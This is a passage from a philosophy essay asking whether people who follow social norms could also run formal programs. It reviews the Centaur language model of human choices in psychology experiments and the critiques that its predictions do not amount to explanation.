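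We still wouldn't know the robot's attitude to the practice. It might represent the light as what its colleagues happen to use, as what will please them, or as what one ought to use. Chalmers says probes work for states like belief but don't obviously extend to goals. A model's written reasoning may mention its goals, but he warns that it often gives false reasons for what the model does and may leave out important ones. For now, the best way to tell these attitudes apart is probably to combine probes with experiments like the one with the popular nurse.

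We might be able to predict everything the robot does from a complete description of its program, without mentioning any attitudes. Chalmers thinks such an explanation could give better predictions but wouldn't show why the robot acted. He accepts explanations of both kinds, as Okrent's claim requires. But he says that if the content of our beliefs depends on our surroundings, as many philosophers think, we can't interpret a machine from its internal states alone. This is even clearer for norms. A probe might show that the robot represents the light as the correct way to announce a meal, but we would have to ask the nurses whether it *is* correct on this ward.

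## Testing the claim by modelling human behaviour with rules

Engineers who build a robot porter know its program but have to find out whether it does what a porter should. We already accept that a human porter acts for ends and follows her ward's norms because she should, but nobody knows whether her brain runs a program. Okrent's second suggestion was therefore to look for "a set of rules which adequately captures our own behavior". If we found one, we might turn out to be the kind of agent he had in mind, one that both acts purposefully in a social practice and follows formal rules.

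Rules that capture human behaviour wouldn't have to specify what we should do. If a pupil always answers 54 when her teacher asks for 7 × 8, rules that capture her behaviour must give 54 too, although the right answer is 56. Searching for such rules is therefore consistent with Okrent's view that no program settles what anyone ought to do. But rules can "capture" behaviour in several senses, and in most of them, capturing our behaviour wouldn't show that we run a program.

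### What "capture" could mean

The least we could ask is that the rules match a record of what someone has done. Suppose a woman hears the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and answers 2, 4, 6 and 8. The rule 2n matches her answers, but so does

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

because one of the brackets is zero whenever n is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The two rules first disagree at n = 5, where 2n gives 10 and the longer rule gives 10 + 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 34. By multiplying the brackets by a suitable number, we can get any fifth answer we like. Multiplying them by −1/8, for instance, gives 7.

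We could also require the rules to predict new behaviour. If the woman's fifth answer is 10, the longer rule is wrong. But if we add a fifth bracket, (n − 5), we get a rule that fits all five answers and gives 132 at n = 6, where 2n gives 12. However many answers we collect, some rival rules will fit them all. We still have good reason to prefer 2n, which is simpler and predicted the fifth answer.

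Even if we knew that she would have answered 2n whatever number n she had heard, we wouldn't know how she does it. She might double the number in one step, or she might count up in twos. Both methods always give the same answer, so asking for more answers wouldn't help. Timing her might, since counting in twos takes longer to reach 200 than 20.

| What the rules match | What could still differ | What this supports |
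|---|---|---|
| What people have done | Everything they haven't done yet | People have fitted the rules so far |
| New behaviour, predicted in advance | Behaviour in untested circumstances | People probably fit the rules in similar cases |
| What people would have done in any circumstances | How they do it | People fit the rules |
| The process inside them, including how it would have gone in other circumstances | What the process is made of | People run this program |

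Only a match with the process supports the claim that people run the program in question. However, if we knew everything a person would do in every circumstance, we could group her brain states by what they would lead her to do, and these groups would follow a table of their own. By Chalmers's simplest definition, she would implement that table, as the bedside lamp implements its table of two states. But the table would be the same whether she doubled or counted in twos. To show that she runs the program that counts in twos, we would have to show that she meets his stricter requirement, that the parts of each of the program's states correspond to separate regions of her brain that affect one another in the right way.

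For a model to be useful, its rules have to match some of the process behind the behaviour, but not every detail. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) cites a remark by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that if we put no restrictions on a model, any program with the right outputs will do, and if we put every possible restriction on it, we end up with a whole human being. For the woman, it would be enough to find brain states that keep count and go up by two at each step, without describing every molecule.

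### Movements and actions

We also have to decide what to count as behaviour. At a red light, a driver presses a pedal, a cyclist squeezes a lever and a pedestrian stands still. Their movements are quite different, but all three have done the same thing, which is to stop for the light.

The same movement can also be different actions. Binz, Akata and colleagues give examples from psychology experiments in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Participants press E in one experiment to report that a letter matches the one they saw two letters earlier, and in another to pick out a word as the odd one out.

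When we record actions, we are already using the practice description. We can't record that a participant reported a match unless we assume that she understood the instructions and was trying to follow them. Rules about actions may be very useful, but they aren't yet formal rules, because someone has to recognise a report or a refusal before the rules can apply to it. So finding good rules about reporting, refusing and promising wouldn't show that people satisfy the program description.

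The search therefore has to use movements, or at least inputs and outputs that a machine could detect without knowing what they mean. Okrent's argument that no law leads from movements to intentions doesn't prevent this, because we already have the practice description of people's intentions and don't need to work them out from the rules. The obstacle is practical, since there may be a simple rule about stopping at red lights but no manageable rule about how feet, hands and legs move when people stop.

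### From Newell and Simon to Centaur

Researchers began looking for rules of this kind in the 1950s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, then working at the Rand Corporation, proposed that a brain and a suitably programmed computer both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, quote Newell and Simon's later statement of this "physical symbol system hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, any large enough system of this sort can be organised to show general intelligence, and anything with general intelligence will turn out, when analysed, to be such a system. If the second claim is true, people satisfy the program description.

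By 1956, Newell and Simon had a program that solved simple puzzles and proved theorems in logic. Simon announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". He and Newell also claimed that their theory could explain and simulate how people solve problems. Trying to match the process as well as the answers, they asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems, and compared what they said with the program's steps. But a person thinking aloud may leave out much of what her brain is doing, and a match on a logic problem is little evidence of how she drives or talks to her neighbours.

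In 1973, Newell complained that psychology had plenty of isolated findings and models but little to connect them (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). He proposed building more general, unified theories that would explain many findings by the same mechanisms. Binz and colleagues took up this ambition in *Nature* in 2025 with a model called Centaur.

Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which keys she pressed and what happened next. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained Centaur to predict only people's responses, not the surrounding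 text.

To test it, they held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. For every choice, Centaur gave a probability p to the response the participant actually made, and received a penalty of −ln p. A probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, so lower is better. The researchers also tried three experiments unlike those in the training data. These were the average penalties:

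| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur did better than these models in all but one of the experiments they covered. In the task with a new story, participants flew on magic carpets, whereas the training data had only spaceships. The training data included slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three, and it included no logical reasoning.

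This is good evidence that Centaur predicts new behaviour, but the comparison is a little unfair to the cognitive models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, whereas here each model used the same setting for everyone.

Some results also seem to bear on the process. The 2024 preprint *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long participants took to respond. This uncertainty accounted for 58% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 40% for Llama's and 38% for the cognitive models'. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing the spaceship task with other stories better than Llama's did.

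But Centaur doesn't take longer over a hard choice. Its speed depends on the hardware, as Orr and colleagues note. Da Pelo and colleagues found that language models that had no training on the spaceship task, and received only a description of its structure, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Models without the special training also matched the brain scans closely. Da Pelo and colleagues explain that the model's and the person's internal states may vary together because both are dealing with the same task, even if they work in quite different ways.

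### Predicting one choice at a time

Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap after fifty turns. A sensible player settles on the first machine and changes to the second some time after the swap. We can predict most of her choices with the rule "she'll do what she did last time", which goes wrong mainly when she switches. But if we simulate a player who follows only this rule, the simulated player tends to stay with one machine however much it loses.

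Namazova and colleagues used this example to show why good predictions aren't enough. When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, its input includes all the choices she has made so far. When it plays by itself, it has only its own earlier choices to go on, and these may lead to situations that no participant faced. Having Centaur play by itself is therefore a better test of whether it would act as people would.

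Binz and colleagues had run Centaur this way on three tasks, with encouraging results. In the "horizon task", people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur earned about as much as people, with an average of 54.12 points against 52.78, and explored to a similar degree. In another task, which involves choosing between spaceships, some of its runs learnt by repeating choices that had been rewarded, some by working out where each spaceship was likely to go, and some by a mixture of the two, as different people do.

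Namazova and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the horizon task. They found that how often Centaur chose the better machine on each turn didn't change with the number of turns left the way it does for people. Both results can be right, since two players can earn the same total through different choices. When the slot machines swapped, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed machines. The comparison was with simulated players who followed a simple learning rule, not with people. But in a card-sorting test that Centaur wasn't trained on, where the correct rule changes without warning, it kept to the old rule much more often than people do.

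In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. A person who read this would presumably press J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the participants' earlier responses, it still beat the cognitive models on two of the tasks. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data and doesn't really understand instructions.

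The test with the instruction to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text still showed a participant who kept pressing other keys. A human reader predicting her next choice would soon ignore the instruction too. The test with only the earlier responses is better evidence, because it shows that the sequence of key presses alone can be enough to beat a cognitive model. But Centaur did best with the original text, so it was using more than the sequence.

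### Prediction and explanation

Critics say that Centaur wouldn't explain anything even if it passed all these tests. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't imply explaining it, and that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind. Orr and colleagues call it a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism for how people think.

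They support this with an example. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, so finding that they did would prove the theory wrong. They argue that Centaur could have learnt that pattern as easily as the real one. They also point out that the model has about 7,000 times as many adjustable numbers as Psych-101 has choices. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the extra training changed only about ten numbers per choice, and the tests on new participants show that Centaur did more than memorise. Still, Centaur's results don't show that people run the same program as it does.

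Binz and colleagues used Centaur to look for rules that a person could read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people choose the product that more experts like, and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule did fairly well, but it got some choices wrong that Centaur predicted correctly. In these cases, people had chosen the product that fewer experts liked because a better expert liked it.

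The researchers therefore averaged two rules of thumb. One counts every expert equally. The other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the best expert always outweighs the other three combined. For example, if the first and fourth experts like product A, and the second, third and fourth like product B, then B wins by 3 to 2 with equal weights, but A wins by 1.125 to 0.875 with unequal weights. A wins overall if the unequal weights make up more than 80% of the average. The averaged rule predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine rules of thumb rather than simply adding up weighted ratings.

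That conclusion goes beyond the data. If the unequal weights make up 90% of the average, the result is the same as adding up the ratings once with weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, so the two methods give the same answer for every possible pair of products. The experiment gives evidence against the original study's weights, which were the experts' success rates. It can't show whether a participant applies two rules and averages the results or uses a single set of weights.

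Finding readable rules is still progress, because researchers can then test them in other ways, such as by timing people or interrupting them halfway through a task. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes similar work and reports that theories built from simulated data can hold for people too. Centaur simulated 25 participants for each of fifty experiments, and the researchers checked the resulting theories against ten experiments on people.

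Centaur also relied on researchers who understood each experiment to turn it into text by hand and decide what to include. The participants often saw pictures or had to respond quickly, and Orr and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the text version. Centaur's rules therefore lead from a written description of an experiment to a key press, and don't cover how a person gets from what she sees and hears to what she does.

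### If the rules were complete

If researchers found rules that matched the steps people's brains go through, including the steps they would have gone through in other circumstances, then people would satisfy the program description. People already satisfy the practice description, so this would show that one agent can satisfy both, without anyone having to build a robot porter.

Such a program wouldn't show that intentions are unreal. A driver whose brain ran it would still stop at red because one should, and would change her behaviour if the law reversed the lights. The program would explain how she manages this. Someone might object that it leaves her intentions no role, but this applies Malcolm's argument about nerves to programs, and Goldman's reply works just as well here.

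Successfully modelling human behaviour with rules also wouldn't show that any other system running the same rules has intentions. We already know, without the rules, that people take part in social practices, but we would have to find out whether another system does. Davidson's example of a copy of himself created by lightning shows that this is true even of something physically just like a person. Similarly, a pollster's program that correctly predicted every vote in an election wouldn't have voted. To vote, it would have to be on the electoral roll and cast a ballot in order to choose someone.

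We would learn less if the search for rules failed, because an observer could look for a long time without finding rules that exist, as Turing's small program on the Manchester computer showed. And even if people don't run programs, a robot porter that does might still knock, or press the button for the light, because porters on its ward should do so.
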